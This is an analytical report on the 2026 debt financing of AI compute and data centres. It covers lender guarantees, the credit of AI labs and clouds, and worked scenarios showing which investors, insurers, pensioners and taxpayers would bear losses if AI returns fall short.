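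The $35 billion Broadcom financing gives a rough idea of how much lenders value a strong guarantor. The senior debt, which Broadcom backs, pays 5.75%. About $4.4 billion of junior debt depends on Anthropic's own credit, and investors bought it at a yield of around 8.5%. The same chips are behind both, but junior lenders also get paid later, so the 2.75-point gap overstates the difference in credit.

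### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is a highly successful AI cloud company, but it borrows heavily. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion in the third quarter. It made $207 million of operating income but owed $846 million in interest, so it lost money overall. It had $46.9 billion of debt and expected to spend $37–39 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue.

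These figures would look stronger if CoreWeave stopped growing, because it borrows to buy equipment months before customers start paying for it. At the end of September it had $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue. The risk is that it must keep raising money to build what it has promised.

Some of that money now comes from customers. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter. Without those advances, its operations would have used more cash than they brought in. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. This money is less risky for CoreWeave than more debt, but the company will later have to provide computing that customers have already paid for, which leaves less new cash for lenders in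 those years.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | None from the major agencies | BB+ from KBRA, none from the major agencies | Below investment grade |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $16.8bn | $3.66bn |
| Revenue at that pace for a year | $40bn | $67bn | $15bn |
| Cash flow | Expects to use up $45bn in 2026 | Generated $3.45bn in the first half of 2026 | Used up about $7.5bn in the third quarter |
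| Debt | Not published | $6.2bn of convertible notes in June | $46.9bn in September |
| Compute commitments or planned spending | $750bn through 2030 | $451.6bn through 2030 | $37–39bn in 2026 |
| Average per year | $150bn | $106bn | $38bn |
| Yearly average as a multiple of yearly revenue | 3.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the labs' figures are mostly payments for computing over several years, while CoreWeave's is one year's spending on equipment it will own. A fast-growing company can also sensibly commit to spending more than it earns today. Even so, all three need much higher revenue or new money from investors to carry out their plans.

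### The evidence that demand is real

Revenue growth is the best reason to think that tenants will pay. Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), counted $100 billion of combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Annualised figures can be unreliable. OpenAI's October figure of about $50 billion was $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month earlier. But the two labs' actual revenue in the third quarter was $26.8 billion, or $107 billion a year, so Todd's count looks about right. Superforecasters had expected them to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year.

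Anthropic is also earning more revenue per dollar it spends on compute, up from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than $2 by the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a lab could cut its prices substantially and still cover its compute costs. The number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900, so its own income doesn't depend on a handful of customers.

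Customers also behave as if compute is scarce. In early 2026, they had booked most new capacity months ahead, and CoreWeave's contracted future revenue grew by 27% between June and September.

Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 110% from a year earlier. This is limited evidence that tenants can pay, because it shows that buyers could find the money for chips but not that they will earn it back. The chip shortage may also be easing. In early December The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips.

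### How much of the rent comes from investors

A company renting chips can pay from its sales or from money it has raised. AI companies rely heavily on raised money, which can disappear quickly. Venture capital investors put more than $400 billion into AI companies in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and about 70% of such funding is spent on compute. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, gave these figures as evidence that demand is strong (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*).

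The same figures show how much of the demand depends on fundraising. Seventy per cent of $400 billion is $280 billion, although companies will spend it over several years. Anthropic's total revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion. If investors became less willing to fund AI companies, many tenants would have to spend less on compute even if their customers kept paying.

Investors were already more selective by the autumn. Anthropic completed a record share sale in November, but at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, below the $1.8–2.0 trillion discussed in October. OpenAI cut its funding round back to $20 billion. Two of its investors said it might have to go public below the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking.

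Lenders also risk losing tenants that can still afford to pay. Some contracts end well before the debt does, as with CoreWeave's August loan and Meta's Hyperion campus. Anthropic could cancel about 30%, by value, of the $630 billion of compute contracts that Tully examined. Cancelling would help Anthropic cut costs in a slump, but its suppliers and their lenders would lose the rent.

### Why many loans can carry the same risk

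The seven large chip financings of 2026 described earlier total about $100 billion, and SpaceX, xAI and Anthropic account for 86% of it. *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026) reports that Broadcom launched another financing of $63 billion for Anthropic's chips in late October. If that deal is completed in full, the total will rise to about $163 billion and the same companies' share to 91%.

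Their finances are connected too. Anthropic's prospectus lists SpaceX as a compute supplier, so SpaceX's income depends partly on Anthropic. An investor who owns both the SpaceX chip notes and the Anthropic debt is less diversified than they appear, despite having two borrowers and two sets of chips. Amazon, Broadcom and Alphabet, which supply Anthropic with compute or chips, may also lend it up to $77 billion through convertible notes. Tony Trzcinka of Impax Asset Management thinks Anthropic's current balance sheet supports an investment-grade rating, but says rating agencies will have to weigh these circular relationships, among other things.

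Suppose a fund makes ten loans of $1 billion, each with a 5% chance of default. If the tenants are unrelated, the chance that five or more loans default is about one in 16,000. If all ten loans depend on the same tenant, there is a 5% chance that they all default together. The expected number of defaults is 0.5 in both cases, but a ruinous loss is far more likely when the loans share a tenant.

With chips, the average loss is also higher when tenants fail together, because a new tenant is hardest to find when many are in trouble. Suppose the fund loses 10% of a loan when one tenant fails in a healthy market, because another tenant soon takes the chips, but 50% when demand has collapsed. With the same chance of default on each loan, the expected loss is $50 million if the tenants fail independently and $250 million if they all fail together in a slump.

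Nvidia's argument that chips can be moved to a new tenant is strongest when a lab fails because a rival has a better model. The lab's customers would probably move to the rival, which would need more compute and might take over the same chips. A sudden loss of funding would be much harder on lenders, since investors tend to lose confidence in the whole industry at once.

Hyperscalers provide some protection because they have other income. But they also sell a lot of compute to the AI labs and rent some of their own capacity from AI clouds. In a slump, they would probably pay the rent they owed but renew fewer leases and use their own spare chips to compete for the remaining customers. A lender would therefore be well protected only if the hyperscaler's contract lasted until the end of the loan without needing a renewal.

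### AI credit markets in autumn 2026

The fall in technology shares between October and December gave some indication of how lenders treat these companies under stress. On 5 November, just after the Democrats won control of Congress, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Many of the winning Democrats had promised to restrict data centres.

Bond investors had been wary of AI well before that. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September investors were cautious about AI companies' bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. By 5 November, investment-grade AI bonds yielded 1.48 percentage points more than US government bonds, compared with 0.77 points for other investment-grade companies, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026). On $8 billion of debt, that difference costs a borrower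 about $57 million a year.

AI companies also had to offer higher yields to sell new bonds. A new-issue concession is the extra yield a borrower pays compared with its existing bonds. 华尔街见闻 reports that in early November it averaged about 0.18 percentage points for AI deals and less than 0.07 points for others. The AI average since the start of 2025 had been about 0.08 points. These concessions are small for companies like Microsoft, and the five hyperscalers still sold $67 billion of bonds in little more than a week.

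Much of the extra cost probably came from the volume of debt rather than fear that hyperscalers would default. AI companies' share of the main investment-grade bond index rose from 2.7% at the start of 2025 to 5.1% in late October 2026, and many funds limit how much they hold of one company or industry. Goldman warned that spreads would probably widen further by early December. The warning is credible partly because Goldman earns fees from selling such bonds, which gives it a reason not to discourage buyers.

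Companies with weaker credit had a much harder time, as the deals below show.

| Borrower or measure | Earlier in 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, unsecured debt | 9.625% (June) | About 14–15% |
| CoreWeave, investment-grade loan backed by contracts | About 5.9% fixed (March) | 7–7.5% in early talks |
| QTS, private notes and bank loan | No comparable deal | Sought $800m, cut to $300m |
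| SpaceX, notes for Nvidia chips | No comparable deal | Sought $40.2bn, raised to about $44bn |

In November CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company did not intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. It planned to borrow against customer contracts instead, at about half the yield on its unsecured bonds. That loan would still cost more than a similar one in March, but the unsecured yield rose by far more. The comparison between the two loans is rough because the customers and general interest rates may differ.

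QTS, Blackstone's data centre company, set out in October to raise about $800 million privately. Some investors thought the yield was too low, and others had limited room for more QTS debt because they already held some, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Blackstone chose to raise less rather than offer a higher yield. It sold $100 million of seven-year notes at about 2.45 percentage points over the benchmark, and a $200 million bank loan was still to be priced in mid-November.

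The QTS deal counts against Jon Gray's hope that lenders will focus on the asset rather than the borrower. QTS owns buildings with power, which are better collateral than chips, yet some investors reached their limits on exposure to QTS as a company. But one small deal is weak evidence about the whole market. The SpaceX notes were about 150 times larger and attracted more demand than the firms had planned for.

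Banks and loan investors also tightened terms, even on projects where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, and some AI clouds shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. SpaceX is large and has investment-grade ratings, but the $25 billion of bonds it sold in June also fell in price after the sale.

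The wider credit market stayed fairly calm. Investment-grade spreads rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). But the weakest companies, rated CCC, had to pay more than 12 percentage points above the government's rate. Lenders were distinguishing between borrowers, which is healthier than a general refusal to lend but bad for the companies the platforms are supposed to help.

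Lenders' confidence came under more strain in the autumn than tenants' ability to pay. OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave all reported higher revenue for the third quarter, and demand did not fall so far that lenders had to find new tenants for large amounts of compute. The election may have helped lenders whose data centres were already running. Goldman estimated that local bans could affect about 45% of planned US data centre capacity, which would make existing capacity scarcer but threaten loans to unfinished projects.

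Higher yields on public debt could push more borrowers towards Nvidia's platforms, if the six firms can find investors willing to accept lower yields. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing in credit markets to grow by about 31% in 2027, to $685 billion, with almost all of the increase coming from private credit.

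## Who loses, and in what order, if AI returns fall short

Borrowing became more expensive for AI companies in the autumn of 2026, although no large tenant is known to have missed its rent. If AI earns much less than its backers expect, some tenants will eventually miss theirs. The losses would fall on several groups of investors before reaching anyone's annuity or pension.

### The usual order of losses

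The tenant's shareholders lose first. Rent comes out of revenue before shareholders earn anything, so disappointing sales reduce the value of their shares while lenders still receive every payment. If the tenant goes bankrupt, its shares usually become worthless, and the SPV joins the other creditors in claiming what it is owed.

The SPV's owners lose next, since they receive only what is left after debt payments. Any guarantor then pays, up to its cap. Junior lenders absorb any remaining shortfall, and senior lenders lose money only if the junior lenders have lost everything.

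A guarantor's place in this order depends on its contract. A company that guarantees the rent may pay before the SPV's owners lose anything, because its payments replace the tenant's. Broadcom seems to come much later in the $35 billion financing of Anthropic's chips. It has promised to cover the shortfall if Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for too little, but that promise protects only the senior notes, according to Stefan Hepp's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (Chicago Booth). The junior noteholders would presumably lose their money before Broadcom paid anything.

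### When each promise pays

Residual-value support protects lenders against a fall in the equipment's value, while a lease guarantee protects them against missed payments. A tenant can keep paying while the chips become nearly worthless, or stop paying while they are still valuable, so lenders with only one of these protections are exposed to the other risk.

| Promise | What triggers it | What the guarantor provides | Example |
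|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-value support | The equipment is worth less than agreed at a set date | Part of the shortfall in value | Nvidia's offer to the new platforms |
| Lease guarantee | The tenant defaults | Some of the tenant's payments | Nvidia's guarantees in Ohio |
| Capacity purchase | An AI cloud can't find a better-paying customer | Payment for computing time | Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds |
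| Tenant's value guarantee | The tenant leaves and the site sells for too little | The shortfall from a guaranteed minimum | Meta's guarantee for Hyperion |

All of these depend on the guarantor's own finances. Hepp points out that Broadcom's credit depends partly on AI chip sales, so its guarantee would be weakest in the conditions most likely to trigger it. The same is true of Nvidia, although it has far more profit to absorb a loss.

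For the new platforms, nobody outside the negotiations can yet say whether Nvidia would pay after an early default. Nvidia's August description doesn't mention default. Nvidia also hasn't said who would value the chips, whether it would pay before or after the SPV's owners lost their stake, or how soon lenders would receive the money.

### A default after two years

In the version of the worked loan that leaves $2.5 billion due at the end, the SPV still owes $5.99 billion of its original $8 billion after two annual payments. If the tenant then defaults and lenders sell the chips for $3.5 billion, the owners lose their entire stake and the lenders are $2.49 billion short, or about 42% of the balance.

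Nvidia's support would be capped at 25% of the cost of the systems, or $2.5 billion, which is almost exactly enough. But it would help only if the contract applied on default and measured the shortfall from a high enough value. Under a minimum-value guarantee of $2.5 billion, Nvidia would owe nothing, because the chips sold for $3.5 billion. Under a first-loss guarantee, it would owe the full $2.5 billion if the parties had expected the chips to be worth $6.4 billion by then.

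The split between lenders depends on how much of the debt is senior and how much is junior. Suppose senior lenders provided three quarters and junior lenders one quarter, and the SPV has repaid both at the same pace. Junior lenders would now be owed $1.50 billion and senior lenders $4.49 billion.

| Who loses | Nvidia pays nothing | Nvidia pays up to $2.0bn | Nvidia pays up to $2.5bn |
|---|---|---|---|
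| SPV's owners | Their whole stake | Their whole stake | Their whole stake |
| Nvidia | None | $2.00bn | $2.49bn |
| Junior lenders | $1.50bn | $0.49bn | None |
| Senior lenders | $0.99bn | None | None |

The owners' net loss is smaller than the $2 billion they put in. If the rent left $1.35 for every $1 of debt payments, they could have taken out about $1 billion over the two years, and they would not normally have to return it. Lenders can limit these withdrawals by requiring the SPV to keep cash in reserve.

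Delay would increase the lenders' loss. If the chips lost 40% of their value each year and the sale took six months, they would fetch about $2.7 billion. With unpaid interest, the shortfall would grow from $2.49 billion to nearly $3.5 billion, before legal costs and the cost of keeping the machines running.

### Three ways for AI returns to fall short

The same loan could get into trouble because one tenant fails, because rents fall everywhere, or because nobody will refinance it. Different people would bear the losses in each case.

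| | One tenant fails while demand holds | Rents fall across the market | Credit markets close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Pays if it guaranteed the rent | Pays on several kinds of promise and loses sales | Loses sales, then pays if customers run out of cash |
| Fund investors | Late payments and perhaps small losses | Large losses on junior debt | Losses on forced sales, and slower withdrawals |
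| Insurers' owners | Little or nothing | Losses on senior debt | Lower profits, and losses if they must sell debt |
| Policyholders | Nothing | Nothing unless their insurer fails | Delays if their insurer runs short of cash |
| Pensioners | Little, mostly through shares | Lower 401(k) balances, pressure on pension funds | Lower 401(k) balances |
| Banks | Little or nothing | Some losses on senior loans | Short-term loans they can't pass on |
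| Taxpayers | Nothing | Higher public pension costs | Possible cost of emergency support |

### One tenant fails while demand holds

Lenders would do better to find a new tenant than to sell the chips in a hurry. Suppose the tenant in the worked loan fails after two years, the chips sit idle for six months, and a new tenant then pays 10% less. The SPV's collections would fall from about $1.97 billion a year to $0.88 billion in the third year, $0.57 billion less than it owes its lenders that year.

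In each of the fourth and fifth years it collects $1.77 billion, about $0.31 billion more than the regular payment. The surplus is just enough to clear the arrears with interest by the end of the loan. Lenders receive some of their money late, and the owners receive nothing for three years. Repaying the final $2.5 billion still depends on what the chips are worth.

Somebody would also have to pay for power, space and staff during the idle months. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner therefore advises lenders to make sure a project has enough cash to survive downtime. The lenders who can take over xAI's Colossus cluster, for example, would need that cash until a new customer started paying rent.

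Legal restrictions can narrow the choice of new tenants or buyers. Banks in Asia have been working on a loan of $3–4 billion for GPUs in an Indonesian data centre, according to 9fin, a credit news service. Some of the expected users are Chinese companies that face legal restrictions on buying certain chips. If the borrower defaulted, these companies might be unable to buy the GPUs they were using.

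Savers would bear little of this loss, because the tenant's shareholders and the SPV's owners would absorb most of it. Nvidia might lose money on shares in the failed company, but it could also sell more chips to the rival that took that company's customers. In Ohio, Nvidia would be among the first to pay, because it has guaranteed some of OpenAI's payments there.

### Rents fall across the market

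If rents fell everywhere, lenders would probably renegotiate many leases instead of seizing the chips. Suppose the worked loan's tenant can pay only 60% of its original rent after the second year, or about $1.18 billion a year. Three years of that rent, plus chips worth $0.78 billion at the end, would then be worth about $3.8 billion, discounted at 6%. Lenders would lose more than a third of the balance by accepting the lower rent, but 42% by selling the chips for $3.5 billion.

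Each concession makes the next one more likely, because other tenants can point to the lower rent. Defaults also spread when companies owe each other money. *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a November working paper in which Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su modelled this. Removing the knock-on effects between key firms reduced private losses in their modelled downturn by about 30%. They also found substantial equity cushions beneath existing debt, but in their model leverage rises as the industry expands.

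#### What Nvidia would lose

*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) explains how Nvidia's promises to buy capacity from AI clouds protect lenders. Banks work out how much an AI cloud could repay if Nvidia were its only customer, and generally require at least $1.30 of cash for every $1 of debt payments. In that case, the AI cloud's owners would roughly break even or lose a little, but the lenders would still be repaid.

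The research firm's example uses an average guaranteed price of $2.36 per chip per hour. If market rents averaged $1.50 and Nvidia resold all the capacity at that price, it would lose $0.86 an hour on each chip, or about $750 million a year on 100,000 chips. It would lose more if it couldn't resell the capacity.

The payments would at least come due gradually. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its capacity agreements with AI clouds and its leases meant for other companies could together cost it no more than $9 billion in any financial year before 2032. Nvidia would probably lose much more from lower sales. If its profit fell to half its October pace for a year, it would earn about $130 billion less, which is more than the maximum it could owe under all its guarantees.

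#### From junior debt to savers

Investors in private-credit funds would take the first large losses among lenders, because these funds hold much of the junior debt. If a fund has a tenth of its assets in compute loans that lose 42%, it loses 4.2% of its assets. If it borrowed half the money it invested, its investors lose 8.4% of their money, while a bank that lent to the fund loses nothing.

Hepp estimates that a severe fall in the value of AI companies would cause permanent credit losses of $60–140 billion. The losses would fall first on private-credit funds and specialist AI infrastructure funds, and through them mainly on pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers. They would equal about 11–26% of the roughly $545 billion of AI debt that Hepp counts apart from the hyperscalers' own bonds. This comparison is rough because some of the hyperscalers' bonds could lose money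 too and Hepp had to estimate the private-credit portion.

In the same scenario, AI-related shares lose $10–14 trillion, at least 100 times as much as lenders lose at either end of the range. An index fund therefore exposes most people saving for retirement to much more AI risk than an annuity does.

Spreading money across several kinds of AI investment would help less than it appears. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, found that shares in data centre property companies used to move about half as much as the US market and now move about as much. A pension fund that bought them for steady rental income may see them fall along with its technology shares.

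Banks would probably lose less than in 2008 because they mostly hold senior debt. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a European Central Bank scenario in which banks do not bear most of the loss. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an AI bust as an extremely rare event that could hurt banks.

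Losses could take years to appear, because lenders can extend or rewrite private loans without announcing it. Hepp expects a series of delayed projects, restructurings and lower valuations instead of a sudden crisis. Recognizing losses slowly makes a panic less likely, but it also lengthens the period in which investors can gain by leaving a fund early.

### Credit markets close

A borrower can be unable to repay its debt even if its tenant has paid every bill. In the worked loan, the SPV owes its last $2.5 billion at the end of the fifth year. If the chips have lost 20% of their value each year, they are then worth $3.28 billion, which covers the debt. But if no one will refinance the debt and few companies can afford to buy the chips, the SPV still can't pay.

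Nvidia's residual-value support might not help, because the chips are worth more than the debt. The simplest solution would be for the lenders to wait. If they spread the $2.5 billion over three more years and raised the rate to 10%, the SPV would owe about $1.01 billion a year. It could pay that if the chips still earned about half what they did when new. Lenders would then lose no principal, though their own investors would wait longer for their money.

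Waiting would be harder for AI clouds, which need new loans to finish what they have promised to build. In October, Nebius took a 364-day bridge loan from Citi while the market for lower-rated bonds was effectively shut, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A company normally repays a bridge loan by selling bonds. If it can't sell them, the bank has to extend the loan or push the company towards default. In this scenario, banks could therefore have trouble sooner than insurers.

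Elon Musk wrote that month that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, agrees and expects a wave of borrowers who can't refinance, because their chips are losing value faster than the borrowers are repaying their loans. Musk's company SpaceX competes with some of these borrowers and would benefit if they failed. His claim also looks too strong, since CoreWeave was discussing an investment-grade loan in the autumn, although at a higher rate than in March.

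Weaker borrowers were paying more, though. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Even with Meta as a tenant, the debt was evidently not easy to sell. The Federal Reserve had also just raised interest rates, as The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reported. If the loan in the worked example had a floating rate that the SPV had not hedged, an extra percentage point would add $60 million a year in interest on the balance after two years.

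A credit freeze can eventually produce the fall in rents that lenders fear. AI companies can often borrow because investors expect them to be paid under long contracts. If investors lose faith in those contracts, the companies' values fall, they can borrow less, and they buy less compute, which gives investors another reason for doubt. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind Hepp's estimates, calls this financing "reflexive" for that reason. Nvidia would lose orders early, long before most of its guarantees came due.

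### What protects policyholders

An insurer's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes, absorbs losses before annuity holders do. US life insurers' capital and surplus equals about 9% of their investments. If every compute loan lost 42%, an insurer with average capital would lose all of that capital once such loans reached about 21% of its investments. If it held only senior debt and lost 22%, as in the default above, the threshold would be about 40%. Few insurers are likely to hold nearly that much compute debt, but other investments could lose money at the same time.

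State regulators are supposed to step in before an insurer's capital runs out. They can stop it from selling policies, replace its managers and restrict withdrawals while they look for a buyer. If the insurer cannot be saved, policyholders are paid before its ordinary creditors, but lenders that hold collateral, such as the Federal Home Loan Banks, can take that collateral first.

State guaranty associations then cover policyholders up to a limit, which for annuities is $250,000 per person in most states and higher in some. Suppose a failed insurer has 90 cents of assets for every dollar it owes. A retiree with a $100,000 annuity would be fully covered. A retiree with a $400,000 annuity would be covered for $250,000 and recover perhaps 90% of the remaining $150,000, so they would lose about $15,000.

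State guaranty associations hold little money in advance. After an insurer fails, they charge the surviving insurers, usually up to a yearly limit of around 2% of premiums. This works well for a single failure, but it would be slower if several insurers failed together, because the survivors would also be losing money on AI debt. Many states let insurers deduct these charges from their taxes over several years, so taxpayers pay part of the bill.

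Policyholders can also be hurt by delays in getting their money. North Carolina's insurance regulator took control of Colorado Bankers Life in 2019, after its owner had put much of the insurer's money into his other companies. Many policyholders could not freely withdraw their savings until guaranty associations took over in late 2024. The case shows what can happen when an insurer lends heavily to businesses connected to its owner, though it did not involve AI.

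Claims on data-centre policies could also use up an insurer's capital. *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that data-centre financing can combine loans, insurance policies and payments tied to construction milestones, and that one failure can cause losses for both backers and insurers.

### Pensioners and taxpayers

Employers normally make up the losses of a traditional pension fund. If a private employer fails, federal insurance funded by employers' premiums pays pensions up to about $90,000 a year for someone who retires at 65. Some companies have paid an insurer to take over their pensions. Their retirees lose the federal coverage and rely instead on the insurer and the state guaranty associations.

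Public pension funds have no such insurance. Taxpayers usually cover their losses through higher contributions, though some states can also reduce future benefit increases.

Nobody has promised a public rescue of AI lenders. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Governments have abandoned similar positions in past crises, and they might act to protect insurers or banks even if they let AI companies fail. West (2026) told the Senate banking committee in June that AI firms were taking risks that the wider economy and the public would also bear. Even without a bailout, a sharp fall in AI investment would hurt the public by reducing employment and tax revenue.

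### What the managers lose

Managers lose much less than their clients on debt that the clients own. If a client fund lost all $1.50 billion of junior debt in the default above, a manager charging 0.65% a year would lose about $10 million in annual fees but keep the fee it earned for arranging the deal.

A manager can lose its own investment in the fund, often 1% to 5% of the total, as well as future fees. At 2%, its share of the $1.50 billion loss would be $30 million. It may also have to return performance fees from earlier profits if later losses erase those profits. A bank or manager that has committed to buy debt before finding investors can be left holding it if demand falls.

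For a manager that owns an insurer, the largest potential loss is the insurer's value. Apollo could lose its investment in Athene, and KKR its investment in Global Atlantic. An owner generally doesn't have to put in more than it has already invested or promised, but each would probably add money to save its insurer, because customers would otherwise stop buying its annuities.

This difference affects how carefully firms choose loans. Van Nieuwerburgh cites early research by Gete and Mercader suggesting that some lenders now make data centre mortgages mainly to sell them on. Lenders did the same with home loans before 2008, and many checked their borrowers less carefully as a result. A manager that must keep a large part of each loan has more reason to turn down a bad one.

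### Defaults and recoveries so far

As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a large loan against AI chips that had defaulted and left lenders with a known recovery. That is only mildly reassuring because most of these loans are new. It also means that the 42% loss above, which is based on invented numbers, can't be checked against experience.

Data centre debt has shown signs of distress. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an unnamed seller offered about a dozen loans worth $500 million in November. One was connected to a site in OpenAI's Stargate programme, where Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events outside its control excuse it from some obligations. *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* (Campbell) reports that a data centre debt deal linked to the trading firm also soured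 in September. Neither event amounts to a default, and a lender may sell loans because it owns too many of one kind.

The closest precedent comes from bitcoin mining, which also uses expensive chips that newer models soon displace. In 2022, two SPVs belonging to Iris Energy, now the AI cloud company IREN, defaulted on roughly $105 million of loans secured by mining machines. The machines earned about $2 million a month, against monthly debt payments of about $7 million. The loans were non-recourse, so the parent company gave up the machines to the lender, NYDIG, but kept its sites.

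NYDIG took the dispute to court, and IREN paid about $20 million to settle it in 2025. That was about a fifth of the debt, on top of whatever the machines were worth. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that AI financing often uses similar structures, which separate control of a project from its financial risk. So lenders to an SPV might also end up in court with its parent company. GPUs should hold their value better than mining machines, which can do only one job, but the price of each depends on demand from a single industry.

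How much lenders recover from a failed data centre business depends on who wants to buy it. Cyxtera, a data centre operator, went bankrupt in June 2023 with roughly $1 billion of debt, and Brookfield bought most of its business for $775 million later that year. Demand for data centres was rising quickly, so Cyxtera's bankruptcy resembles a single company's failure in a healthy market. WorldCom failed after the whole telecoms industry had overbuilt, and its main bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.
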